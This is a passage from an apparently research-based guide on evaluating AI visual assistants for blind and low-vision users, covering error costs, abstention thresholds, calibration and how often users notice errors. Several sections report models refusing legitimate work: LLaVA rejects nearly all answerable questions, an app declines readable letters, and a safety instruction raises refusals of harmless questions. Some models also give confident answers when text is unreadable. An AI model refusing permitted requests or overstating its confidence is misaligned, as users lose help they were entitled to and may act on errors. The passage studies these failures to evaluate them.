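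A small panel of blind and low-vision raters can be enough to show which of two systems users prefer. If the raters compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer one system in 70, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. The margin is larger if only a few people make all the choices, because each person's choices tend to be similar. But 100 pairs are far too few to measure an error that occurs once in a thousand answers. Measuring that requires many more answers, and sighted graders or software can check most of them. Blind and low-vision raters' time is better spent deciding which facts matter and judging whether answers are useful.

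### When an automatic grader is good enough

A question doesn't need a judge if it has one short answer that people can record in advance. For example, if the expiry date on a carton is 14 March, simple software can check whether the system gave that date. An automatic grader is also good enough for nightly tests of a single system.

Comparing different systems is riskier, because a judge may be better at finding one system's mistakes than the other's. Suppose a judge catches 80% of misread labels but only 30% of omissions, and never raises a false alarm. Two systems each make 80 errors in 1,000 answers:

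| System | Misread labels | Omissions | Errors the judge finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 54 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 34 |

If a judge catches some types of error more often than others, one system can appear much better than another even when both make the same number of errors. To detect this problem, people can grade a few hundred answers from each system and work out how often the judge catches each type of error. They also need to count its false alarms. A tester can then use these figures to correct the totals. For example, if the judge found 18 omissions and catches 30% of all omissions, the real number is about 60.

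A judge can also reduce the number of answers people have to read, because they can check only the answers it flags and a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 unflagged answers and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of dangerous errors among unflagged answers could still be as high as 1%. That may be acceptable for descriptions of holiday photographs, but for medicine labels, people should check every answer in the test.

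## Weighing errors by consequence and deciding when the system should not answer

Two systems that each make 80 errors in 1,000 answers may not be equally harmful, because one may misname soups while the other misreads medicine doses. To compare them, an evaluator needs to know how much each kind of error harms the people who rely on the answers. The evaluator also needs to know how much those people are harmed by getting no answer, since a system can avoid every error by never answering.

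### Building a cost table with users

An evaluator can ask blind and low-vision users to describe situations in which they use a vision assistant. For each one, they say what would happen if they believed a wrong answer and what they would do if the app declined to answer. The results might look like this:

| Error | If the user believes it | If the app gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a 400 mg tablet label as 200 mg | Takes twice the intended dose | Waits for a helper, and may take the medicine late |
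| Says the path is clear when there is a step | May fall | Walks more slowly and relies on a cane |
| Calls tomato soup chicken soup | Eats an unwanted lunch, or has a reaction if allergic | Scans the barcode or opens the can |
| Calls a non-binary person a woman | Repeats the mistake to others and may hurt the person | Knows less about who is in the picture |

An evaluator can measure the harm of a wrong answer by how many right answers would make up for it. For example, the evaluator might ask how many right answers about soup would make up for one wrong answer that the user believed. Someone might say two for soup and 200 for medicine. Users may not know how dangerous a double dose of a particular drug is, so a pharmacist should help set the number for medicine.

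The same error can need several rows, because its consequences depend on where it happens. Someone whom a navigation aid sends through the wrong door may only have to walk a few extra steps if it leads to an empty office, but may have to explain themselves to strangers if it leads to the wrong bathroom. *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) reports an online survey of 41 blind people about three types of error expected from an indoor navigation aid. How acceptable they found an error depended on its type and on the social and physical setting. They were predicting what they would accept, and might react differently in a real corridor. *Embracing Errors* (Abdolrahmani, Easley and colleagues, 2017) examines in more depth how context affects blind people's acceptance of navigation errors. Alharbi and colleagues cite it for the worry that errors can be stigmatising, as when an app mislabels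 a bathroom sign.

Descriptions of people can also cause social harm, which varies between users. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 25 screen reader users who were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, non-binary, or transgender. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented their race or gender. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said this had harmed them significantly, compared with four of the 17 Black, Indigenous and other participants of colour. Averaging the harm across all 25 would hide that difference.

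A wrong description may harm someone other than the user. If an app misgenders someone in a photograph, the user may never find out, but the person pictured has to live with the result. Ratings of how serious each error is can miss this harm if they come only from users, so evaluators should also ask people whom the system might describe.

Failing to describe people can also harm users. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants got into an argument online with an activist, who accused him of talking to her as men typically talk to women. He had not known she was a woman. Another participant learned only later that a colleague who complained about unequal pay was Black, and felt she had missed a chance to talk about a shared experience. Branham, Abdolrahmani and colleagues consider in *Is Someone There?* how visual information about others could help blind people manage their personal safety,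 which suggests that a missing description can also leave someone less safe.

### When an answer is worth the risk

A simple calculation can turn these costs into a confidence threshold. It is an illustration, and real decisions involve more than it includes. Let p be the system's confidence that its answer is right, and let:

- B = the benefit of a right answer
- C = the cost of an undetected error
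- u = the chance that the user fails to detect an error
- A = the cost of abstaining

Assume for now that an error costs nothing if the user detects it. The answer is right with probability p, which brings the benefit B. It is wrong and undetected with probability (1 − p)u, which costs C. The average values of the two choices are therefore:

- answering: pB − (1 − p)uC
- abstaining: −A

Answering is better when pB − (1 − p)uC > −A. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + uC) > uC − A, so the system should answer when:

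- p > (uC − A) / (B + uC)

Suppose two people use the same app to read labels. A right answer is worth 1 to each of them, and an undetected error costs 20. One has low vision and catches 95% of errors with a magnifier, so u = 0.05. The other has no light perception and catches half of them by other means, so u = 0.5. Their thresholds are:

| User | Abstaining costs nothing (A = 0) | Abstaining costs as much as a right answer is worth (A = 1) |
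|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of errors | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches half of errors | 0.91 | 0.82 |

If the app is 80% confident and not answering has a value of zero, the expected value of answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for the first user and 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 for the second. A developer who sets one confidence threshold for everyone will therefore either withhold useful answers from the first user or give the second user answers that are harmful on average.

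Applied to the cost table, with invented numbers and B = 1 throughout, the rule gives very different thresholds:

| Answer | C | u | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose on a label | 200 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.97 |
| "The path is clear" | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| The kind of soup | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The kind of soup, for someone with an allergy | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| The gender of a stranger in a photograph | 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.89 |

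Most people are better off with an uncertain guess about which soup is in a can than with no answer, but someone with a serious allergy needs near certainty.

Warnings need separate treatment, because silence does harm only if the hazard is real. If a missed step is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the app should warn whenever 100p > 1 − p, where p is its confidence that there is a step, so the threshold is about 1%. It should mention a possible step on very weak evidence but call the path clear only on strong evidence. Morris left open which way to shift the trade-off between precision and recall, and in this example the answer depends on which statement the app is about to make. Constant false alarms would soon become more harmful, though, because people stop listening.

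The assumption that detected errors do no harm is often wrong. A user who spots a bad answer has still lost time, and some errors hurt because the user recognises them. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants, who is neither a man nor a woman, took pictures of themselves with Seeing AI. It sometimes described a 35-year-old woman and sometimes a 50-year-old man, which the participant found funny and frustrating. If a detected error causes a loss of D, the average loss per error rises from uC to uC + (1 − u)D. This sum replaces uC in both places in the formula. With D = 1 and A = 0, the threshold for the user who catches 95% of errors rises from 0.50 to 0.66, while the other user's stays at 0.91.

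The evaluator has to measure u in an experiment with users. How much a user loses when the system abstains depends partly on what they can do next. If a new photograph usually solves the problem, "don't know" delays them by a few seconds. The object recogniser in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) gave that reply when its confidence was low, and the researchers recorded how participants then tried to take a better picture.

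### Checking that confidence matches accuracy

The threshold rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence in a group of answers but gets only 80% of them right. All of these answers pass the 0.91 threshold for the user who catches half of errors, and they harm that user by an average of 1.2 units each.

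To measure calibration, a tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, such as 90–100% and 80–90%. In each group, the tester finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. Expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

- expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

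If a system gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. All of that error comes from the high-confidence answers, which are the ones a strict threshold lets through, so an evaluator should look at each confidence group as well as the average.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a system's confidence is useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a system can get a perfect calibration score by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. A system that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% would answer everything at a threshold of 0.50 and nothing at 0.91, so no threshold could separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

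The Brier score is calculated for each answer as (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then averaged. Lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.90 if the system was 95% confident but only 0.36 if it was 60% confident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this score to test the confidence that 15 leading language models stated in words. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a developer cannot assume that a model's confidence is reliable because its answers are accurate.

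Models that accept images have similar problems. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that these models often stated confidence above 95% in wrong answers. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures, every model had a calibration error above 20 percentage points, however the researchers asked for its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models were underconfident on the easiest version of one task, where they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time, but became overconfident as the task got harder.

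A system calibrated on clear web pictures may be overconfident about a blurred label, so testers need to measure calibration on photographs that blind people took. They also need many answers to check a strict threshold. With 100 answers that the system gave with 97% confidence, the margin of error for accuracy is about 3 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish 97% accuracy from 95%.

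### Scoring systems that can decline

Ordinary accuracy gives a system no reason to abstain, since a wrong guess and an honest "don't know" both score zero. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, proposed a different score, which they call effective reliability. For each question, the system gets:

- the usual accuracy score, up to 1, if the answer is at least partly right
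- −c if the answer is entirely wrong
- 0 if the system abstains

The tester chooses the penalty c and averages the results. Imagine two systems that each receive 100 questions. The last two columns show the total points:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Points if c = 1 | Points if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 60 | −120 |
| Declines when unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57% | 54 | 27 |

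The system that always answers scores higher on accuracy, and it still leads slightly when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. It falls behind once c, the ratio of penalty to credit, exceeds about 1.35.

Whitehead and colleagues found similar reversals with real models on VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday pictures. They trained a small extra network, called a selector, to predict from the picture, question and answer whether the answer was right. The score is a percentage, with 100 the maximum:

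| Model | Accuracy | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, may decline | 64.6 | 47.5 | 17.0 | 3.8 |
| ViLBERT, may decline | 67.5 | 51.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| VisualBERT, may decline | 68.4 | 53.2 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| CLIP-ViL, must answer | 70.0 | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |

CLIP-ViL was the most accurate of the four models and Pythia the least, but at a penalty of 10, Pythia with a selector scored 17.0 and CLIP-ViL without one scored −153.3. ViLBERT also scored higher than the more accurate VisualBERT at a penalty of 100, but the difference was only 0.6 points and came from a single run of each model.

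The penalty c is equivalent to uC in the threshold rule when B = 1 and A = 0. For the two label readers, c would be 0.05 × 20 = 1 and 0.5 × 20 = 10. Whitehead and colleagues tested both values. When they set CLIP-ViL's threshold for a penalty of 1, it answered 79% of questions and got 18% of those answers wrong. When they set it for a penalty of 10, it answered 40% and got 5% of those answers wrong. The second label reader would therefore hear about half as many answers from the same model.

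Developers can also start from the error rate that a user will tolerate. Risk is the error rate among the answers a system gives, and coverage is the share of questions it answers. CLIP-ViL could answer only 6.8% of questions at 1% risk when it used its raw confidence to decide which to answer. Calibrating the confidence values raised coverage to 12.4%, and the selector raised it to 15.7%.

Effective reliability does not penalize abstentions, which suits a user who can easily take another photograph. When abstaining inconveniences the user, an evaluator can subtract a penalty A for each abstention. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, use another score, decision utility, which gives credit for right answers and justified abstentions, and zero for wrong answers and needless refusals. Misreading a dose therefore scores the same as declining to read a clear label, so decision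 utility should not be the only score for medicine labels.

### How well recent models decline

Multimodal models from 2025 rarely declined unless someone told them to. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered exam questions and documents so that about half had no clear answer. On the exam questions with ordinary instructions, GPT-5 declined 4.9% of the unanswerable ones and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. The researchers then tried a stern instruction about the consequences of wrong answers, and separately had another copy of the model check each answer. The published rates imply roughly these totals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 553 questions, of which 300 were answerable:

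| Set-up | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 182 | 368 | 3 |
| Stern instruction | 179 | 255 | 119 |
| Ordinary instructions plus a checker | 115 | 79 | 359 |

The stern instruction removed 113 wrong answers and three right ones. The checker removed 289 wrong answers and 67 right ones, and it declined 356 more questions. If each abstention counts as a loss of 1 unit, the label reader who catches half of errors would gain 289 × 10 − 67 − 356 = 2,467 units from the checker. The one who catches 95% would lose 134 units, because each wrong answer removed counts for 1 unit instead of 10.

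Refusal rates also depended on how the evidence was missing. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 86.4% of questions about documents after the researchers removed the evidence, but only 26.2% of exam questions after they masked or cropped part of the picture. Blind users' photographs are often cropped, although the pictures in this test were exam diagrams rather than labels or rooms.

Vision models could answer few questions about real photographs from VizWiz when their error rate had to stay low. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) had a model zoom in on parts of the picture before answering, and a second, smaller model judged whether the close-up showed the right thing and supported the answer. In one case, the second model rejected an answer because OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had zoomed in on a can in the background instead of the one the user meant. With at most 20%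 of the given answers wrong, o3 could answer 11.7% of the VizWiz questions and Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, could answer 8.1%. On a set of detailed high-resolution pictures, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 95% of the questions with at most 5% of its answers wrong.

The VizWiz figures may be too pessimistic, because crowd workers often disagree about the answers and people scored only 75% in the original study. They still show that a threshold chosen on other pictures may not suit blind users. When the researchers instead asked an existing model to rate each answer from 0 to 100, the ratings were too poor for the model to answer a meaningful share of VizWiz questions while keeping risk at 20%. Developers who build on commercial models may have little besides such ratings to use, since the leading models generally don't provide their internal probabilities.

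A method that reduces one kind of error can make a model less likely to abstain. Zhang and colleagues studied visual contrastive decoding, which compares a model's predictions for a picture with those for a distorted copy, so that the answer depends more on what is visible. Nine open models using this method abstained only three times in a total of 21,816 responses about photographs of food. Adding an instruction to abstain did not fully solve the problem, because the comparison cancelled part of the instruction's effect. Their revised method kept that effect separate. On VizWiz, it improved effective reliability for all nine models at penalties of 1, 10 and 100.

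The position of an instruction can change how often a model declines. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) told three small open models to refuse when the picture lacked evidence. For InternVL3-8B, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 38.9 percentage points when the instruction came before the question and 30.8 when it came after. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they rose by 30.3 and 45.2 points, respectively. Testers should therefore use the app's exact instructions. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that many benchmarks explicitly ask whether a question is answerable, so they do not show whether a model would decline unprompted.

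Testers also need to record the reason for a refusal. Suresh and colleagues sorted refusals into those based on missing evidence, those based on safety, and those that gave no clear reason. An instruction to refuse harmful requests raised one model's refusal rate by 13.2 points, although all the questions were harmless. Some responses combined a refusal with an attempted answer. A reply such as "I can't be sure, but it looks like 200 mg" should count as an answer, because the user may act on the number.

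### Facebook's choice and the case against silence

Facebook had to choose between precision and coverage when it launched automatic alt text in April 2016. Wu, Pique and Wieland (2016) announced the feature in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Help Blind People 'See' Facebook*. It used object recognition to describe photographs for screen reader users. Wu explained in *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text*, an interview published by the American Foundation for the Blind, that the software listed possible tags, such as "pizza" or "dog", and filtered them by confidence.

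Facebook required a precision of at least 0.8 for every tag, and some reached 0.99. At these settings, the software found at least one tag for just over half of the photographs on the site. If leaving a photograph untagged does no harm, tags with a precision of 0.8 do more good than harm on average only when the expected harm of a wrong tag, uC, is less than four times the benefit of a correct one, B. At a precision of 0.99, the limit is 99 times B. A minimum of 0.8 may be enough for identifying a pizza in a friend's holiday picture, but it would be far too low for reading a medicine label.

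*Automatic Alt-text* (2017) reports a two-week trial with about 9,000 users of Apple's VoiceOver screen reader. The researchers randomly assigned them to a test or control group. The test group reported that photographs were easier to interpret and more engaging, and that Facebook was more useful in general. This is good evidence that people valued the feature, but it does not show that Facebook chose the right threshold, because the paper reports no comparison with a version that gave more tags and made more mistakes.

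Some users wanted more than such cautious systems provided. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants called AI descriptions a "teaser" that gave just enough information to show what was missing. Almost all of the 25 participants frequently skipped photographs without descriptions, and four said that the number of undescribed pictures harmed their mental health. For these users, A is clearly above zero. Another participant preferred "something rather than nothing", even if the system got some people's identities wrong.

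When Bennett and colleagues asked about future AI descriptions of race, gender and disability, six participants favoured releasing them and nine wanted developers to deal with the possible harms first. The other ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all. One warned that a wrong first impression takes effort to unlearn, even after a sighted person corrects it. The group was small, and the first author recruited it largely through activist networks, so these proportions may not hold for blind people in general.

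A system can also refuse too often. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions and found that LLaVA, an open model, identified 96.7% of them but also called almost all of the answerable questions unanswerable. Gemini Flash identified only 60% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly rejected 15% of the answerable ones. A tester who looked only at the unanswerable questions would choose LLaVA, which would be nearly useless to someone trying to read their mail.

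A system can abstain inconsistently as well as too often. In the GPT-4o diary study, the app declined 59 of 549 answerable questions, including some requests to read private letters. Yet Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that it gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable. Reducing refusals would not fix this, because the app also answered questions it should have declined.

A system can apply the threshold to each statement and leave out only the doubtful ones, instead of withholding the whole answer. For a blurred label, it could say "ibuprofen tablets, but I can't read the strength" and ask for a closer photograph. The same approach works for descriptions of people. Twenty-four of Bennett and colleagues' participants preferred concrete details, such as hairstyle or skin tone, to guesses about identity when the describer did not know the person. "Someone with short hair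 and a denim jacket" gives the listener something to picture without assigning a gender.

Users could also choose how much risk to accept. Someone might want every guess while browsing photographs but only near-certain answers while sorting medicine. An evaluator should test each risk setting separately.

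## Measuring how many errors users notice

The threshold rule depends on the share of errors that users fail to notice. An evaluator can measure that share with a test:

1. Collect outputs that sighted graders have already marked right or wrong.
2. Give each output to a blind or low-vision participant, along with the object it describes and the tools the person normally uses.
3. Ask whether the output is right and how sure the person is.
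4. Count the answers in a two-by-two table.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Needless rejection |
| Output is wrong | Undetected error | Detected error |

The table gives three useful figures:

- share of errors detected = detected errors / all wrong outputs
- share of right outputs rejected = needless rejections / all right outputs
- share of accepted outputs that are wrong = undetected errors / all accepted outputs

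The share of errors that users detect means little without the share of correct outputs they reject, since someone who rejects everything detects every error. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong shows how often a user would act on an error, but it depends on the system as well as the user. If a user catches half of all errors and never rejects a correct output, 10 of every 90 outputs they accept would be wrong with a system that is 80% accurate, and 1 of every 99 with a system that is 98% accurate.

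### Fifteen products at home

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri ran this test with 12 people. Three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four were legally blind, a category that includes people with useful sight. The researchers delivered 15 products to each person's home and watched them by video. Some products were easy to confuse by touch, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water.

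Participants first heard a list of the 15 products. They then picked one up at random, photographed it with an app, and said whether the app's label was right and how sure they were. After doing this for every product, they repeated the process in a new order, for a total of 30 trials each.

The app used InceptionV3, an older image classifier that the researchers had trained further on 3,375 photographs of these products taken by blind people. It said "Don't know" if its confidence was below 0.4 or spread too evenly across the products. Participants then took more photographs, most often after turning the object to show another side, until the app named a product. The final labels were right 76% of the time.

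On average, participants caught 49% of the errors. The difference between the first round (51%) and the second (46%) was not significant. Participants decided faster in the second round, taking 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8. Individuals varied so much that the margin of error for the 49% is about 20 percentage points either way. A study would need about 40 people to halve that margin.

The average participant's answers were:

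| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Wrong label | 3.67 | 3.17 |

- share of right labels rejected = 0.83 / (21.83 + 0.83) ≈ 4%
- share of accepted labels that were wrong = 3.67 / (21.83 + 3.67) ≈ 14%

About one in seven of the labels that people accepted was wrong. People were "certain" or "very certain" about 90% of the right labels they accepted and 84% of the wrong ones, so their confidence did little to help them tell the two apart. If they had ignored every label they felt unsure about, the share of accepted labels that were wrong would have fallen only from 14.4% to about 13.6%.

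Hong and Kacorri use "false positive" for a wrong label that the participant accepted, while in the peanut example it meant a warning about peanuts that were not there. The wrong labels in their table add up to 6.84 per person, but the reported average is 7.33. The right labels add up correctly, so about six wrong labels across the 12 participants seem to be missing. Depending on how participants judged the missing labels, between 14% and 16% of accepted labels were wrong.

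Before the test, the researchers asked participants about the camera apps they already used, which gave 20 pairings of a person and an app. They asked how often participants verified each app's output, and the most common answer was "never", in nine of the 20 cases. One person said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". In six cases, people said they never came across recognition errors, which could mean that the app made none or that they noticed none. After the test, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify, even though the group had missed about half of them. An evaluator who relied on interviews would have concluded that unnoticed errors were a minor problem.

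The 49% may be too high for daily life, because the researchers asked about every label, which prompted people to look for errors. The list of products also helped them. One participant realised a label was wrong when the app called both LaCroix cans apricot, a clue that someone holding a single can would not have. But people at home also know what they bought, and they may take more care when a mistake would matter.

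Garg and colleagues were still citing the result in late 2025. But it comes from an app that gives one short label, and users of conversational assistants face different errors. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers included incorrect addresses and cooking times, which users cannot check by touch.

### Poor discrimination or a leaning towards acceptance

People can miss errors because they cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because they have doubts and accept the output anyway. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates these causes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, applies it to checking AI output. If H is the share of errors detected and F is the share of right outputs rejected, then:

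- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the user tells wrong outputs from right ones, and is zero if the user rejects both equally often. The leaning, c, measures the user's general tendency to accept or reject outputs, and is positive if the user is reluctant to reject them, right or wrong.

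In the product test, H was 3.17 / 6.84 ≈ 0.46 and F was about 0.04, which give:

- d′ = −0.09 − (−1.79) = 1.70
- c = −½ × (−0.09 − 1.79) = 0.94

Participants could therefore tell right from wrong labels to a useful degree, but they leaned strongly towards acceptance. The next table shows what would happen with 100 labels, 24 of them wrong, if either value changed:

| User | Errors caught | Undetected errors | Right labels rejected |
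|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study (d′ = 1.70, c = 0.94) | 46% | 13 | 3 |
| Same discrimination, no leaning (d′ = 1.70, c = 0) | 80% | 5 | 15 |
| Better discrimination, same leaning (d′ = 3, c = 0.94) | 71% | 7 | 1 |

A general warning to be careful may only make people more suspicious, which lowers c and leads them to reject more correct labels as well as wrong ones. A barcode reader raises d′ because it gives them new evidence about each product.

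Leaning towards acceptance is not necessarily a mistake. If an undetected error and a needless rejection are equally bad, the participants' 16 mistakes are better than the 20 they would have made without any leaning. If an undetected error is ten times as bad, their total cost is 133 units, compared with 65. The best leaning depends on the system's accuracy and on these costs:

- best c = ln[(share right × cost of a needless rejection) / (share wrong × cost of an undetected error)] / d′

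If missing an error is as harmful as rejecting a correct label, the best c is ln(0.76 / 0.24) / 1.70 ≈ 0.68, slightly below the participants' 0.94. If missing an error is ten times as harmful, the best c is about −0.68, which means rejecting a label on fairly slight suspicion. The participants' tendency to accept labels would therefore suit a low-stakes task such as choosing a soft drink, but it would be too strong for sorting medicine.

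These values come from group averages, which hide differences between people. Calculating d′ and c for each participant is better, but someone who hears only seven wrong labels may catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so seven out of seven becomes 7.5 / 8 ≈ 0.94.

People who can examine the evidence themselves may instead reject too much of an AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, hotel reviews, possible deepfakes and other cases with advice from an AI system. The systems were right 77% of the time, which is close to the product recogniser's accuracy. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% of cases where it was wrong. They were poor at telling right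 advice from wrong, and they rejected too much advice overall. The difference could arise because a dermatologist has an opinion about a lesion before hearing the AI's, while a blind person holding an unfamiliar can may have none. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit, so their d′ is comparable but their c has the opposite sign.

### Measures that start from the user's own answer

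Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured it. Thirteen reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), and eight reported under-reliance (rejecting right advice). An evaluator can read both from the two-by-two table.

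Twenty of the studies used a procedure in which participants gave their own answer before they heard the AI's. This makes two further measures possible, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas:

- relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong

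In a hypothetical test, a blind participant shakes each of 100 cans and guesses its contents before hearing the app's answer. In 40 cases the guess is wrong and the app is right, and the participant switches to the app's answer in 36 of them, so relative AI reliance is 90%. In 10 cases the guess is right and the app is wrong, and the participant keeps the guess in 4, so relative self-reliance is 40%. Both measures exclude the other 50 cases, where the guess and the app agree, because agreement does not show whether the participant relied on the app.

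A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's when the two differ. Here it is 42 out of 50, or 84%, but that figure combines 36 good switches with 6 bad ones. For numerical answers, researchers also use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the AI's answer. If someone guesses that a doorway is 2 metres away, hears "6 metres" and settles on 5, they have moved three-quarters of the way.

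All these measures require the user to have some basis for a first answer. A blind person can guess what is in a can from its weight and sound, but has no such clues to the colour of a stranger's coat. An evaluator who forces a guess about the coat would mostly measure luck, so the two-by-two table suits such questions better.

Evaluators need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, whichever measures they choose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, not a significant difference. A developer who published only the overall figure could give the impression that explanations helped people catch errors.

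Trust questionnaires are no substitute for measuring how many errors users notice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may highly trust a system simply because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to. A blind person with no other way to read a letter could have to rely on a system they distrust.

### Wrong captions and conversations with a sighted helper

A yes-or-no judgement works less well for a description, which can give the user a false impression even if they never consciously accept any one statement. In *Toward Scalable Social Alt Text*, Salisbury, Kamar and Morris (2017) instead had people rate how helpful a text would be to visually impaired people, before and after seeing the image. A fall in the rating shows that the text seemed more helpful than it was.

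The researchers used 85 tweets with pictures and captions from Microsoft's CaptionBot. They paired crowd workers so that one could see the picture and the other could not. The worker who could not see it read a caption, or none at all, asked the partner questions, and then wrote a new description. Other workers rated the captions and descriptions from 1 to 5:

| Text | Before seeing the picture | After | Change |
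|---|---|---|---|
| Machine caption | 2.91 | 1.85 | −1.06 |
| Machine caption corrected by a person | 3.63 | 3.74 | +0.11 |
| Description after a conversation that began with the machine caption | 3.92 | 3.64 | −0.28 |
| Description after a conversation that began with the corrected caption | 3.81 | 3.83 | +0.02 |
| Description after a conversation that began with no caption | 3.70 | 3.65 | −0.05 |

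The machine captions misled people, and talking to someone who could see the picture removed most of the effect. Salisbury and colleagues suggest that people who trusted a wrong caption did not know what to ask. For example, someone who believes a picture shows a cat may ask what colour it is, and a helper who answers only that question might never mention that the animal is a dog.

The authors conclude that no caption is often better than a wrong one, but the averages support a narrower claim. Once raters saw the picture, they scored descriptions that began with a machine caption about the same as those that began with no caption (3.64 and 3.65). Before they saw it, they had rated the descriptions that began with a machine caption higher, and a blind reader would never see the picture and revise that opinion. The averages also mix good and bad captions, so the worst captions may have done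 more damage than the averages show.

Nearly all the evidence comes from presumably sighted workers who could not see the picture. Seven blind or visually impaired adults also took part, with three tweets each and a researcher as the helper. The ratings of their descriptions hardly changed, from 3.83 to 3.80. There were only 21 descriptions, and the researcher may have been a better helper than a crowd worker, so this result does not show that blind people are harder to mislead, or how large the effect is among them.

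An evaluator can adapt this method for blind participants by reading them a carefully checked description at the end and asking them to rate the original again. In any case, the evaluator should tell participants which outputs were false before they leave, so that they don't go on believing them.

### Comparing the output with remaining sight

In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people with low vision a phone app that highlights kerbs, pavements, vehicles and other objects in the live camera view. Participants used it outdoors for at least five days each and kept a diary.

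All 12 people noticed errors by comparing the highlights with what they saw themselves. For example, the app treated a car stopper in a parking lot as a kerb and a handrail as a fence. One person noticed that it recognised an upright bicycle but not one that had fallen over. Someone with no sight could not make this comparison, and could check an equivalent spoken message, such as "fence on the right", only by cane or touch, if at all.

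Users with some remaining sight can still find some errors hard to notice. Two participants reported that the app sometimes highlighted a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height. Nine valued the app because it showed them things before they could see them, but at that distance they could not check the highlights against what they saw. Checking also takes attention, and eight participants said that the app divided theirs between the screen and their surroundings. One said, "when I'm watching the phone, I'm not watching where my feet are going."

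The study cannot show what share of errors users notice, because participants' diaries contain only the errors they noticed. On a set of test photographs, the app's detector missed 79% of crosswalks and 17% of cars, yet every participant's typical rating of its accuracy was at least 3 out of 5. The ratings covered different scenes and many kinds of object, so they do not contradict the test results, but the two together show why an evaluator needs an independent record of errors. With consent, participants could save short screen recordings as they walk, and sighted graders could later mark the errors. The evaluator could then calculate the share of those errors that participants had reported, separately for blind and low-vision users.

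### Whether better accuracy removes the problem

Developers might reply that the solution is simply to make fewer errors. Suppose the product recogniser's error rate fell from 24% to 5%, but the remaining errors were harder to notice, so that users missed 80% of them instead of 50%:

- undetected errors before = 0.24 × 0.5 = 12% of all answers
- undetected errors after = 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of all answers

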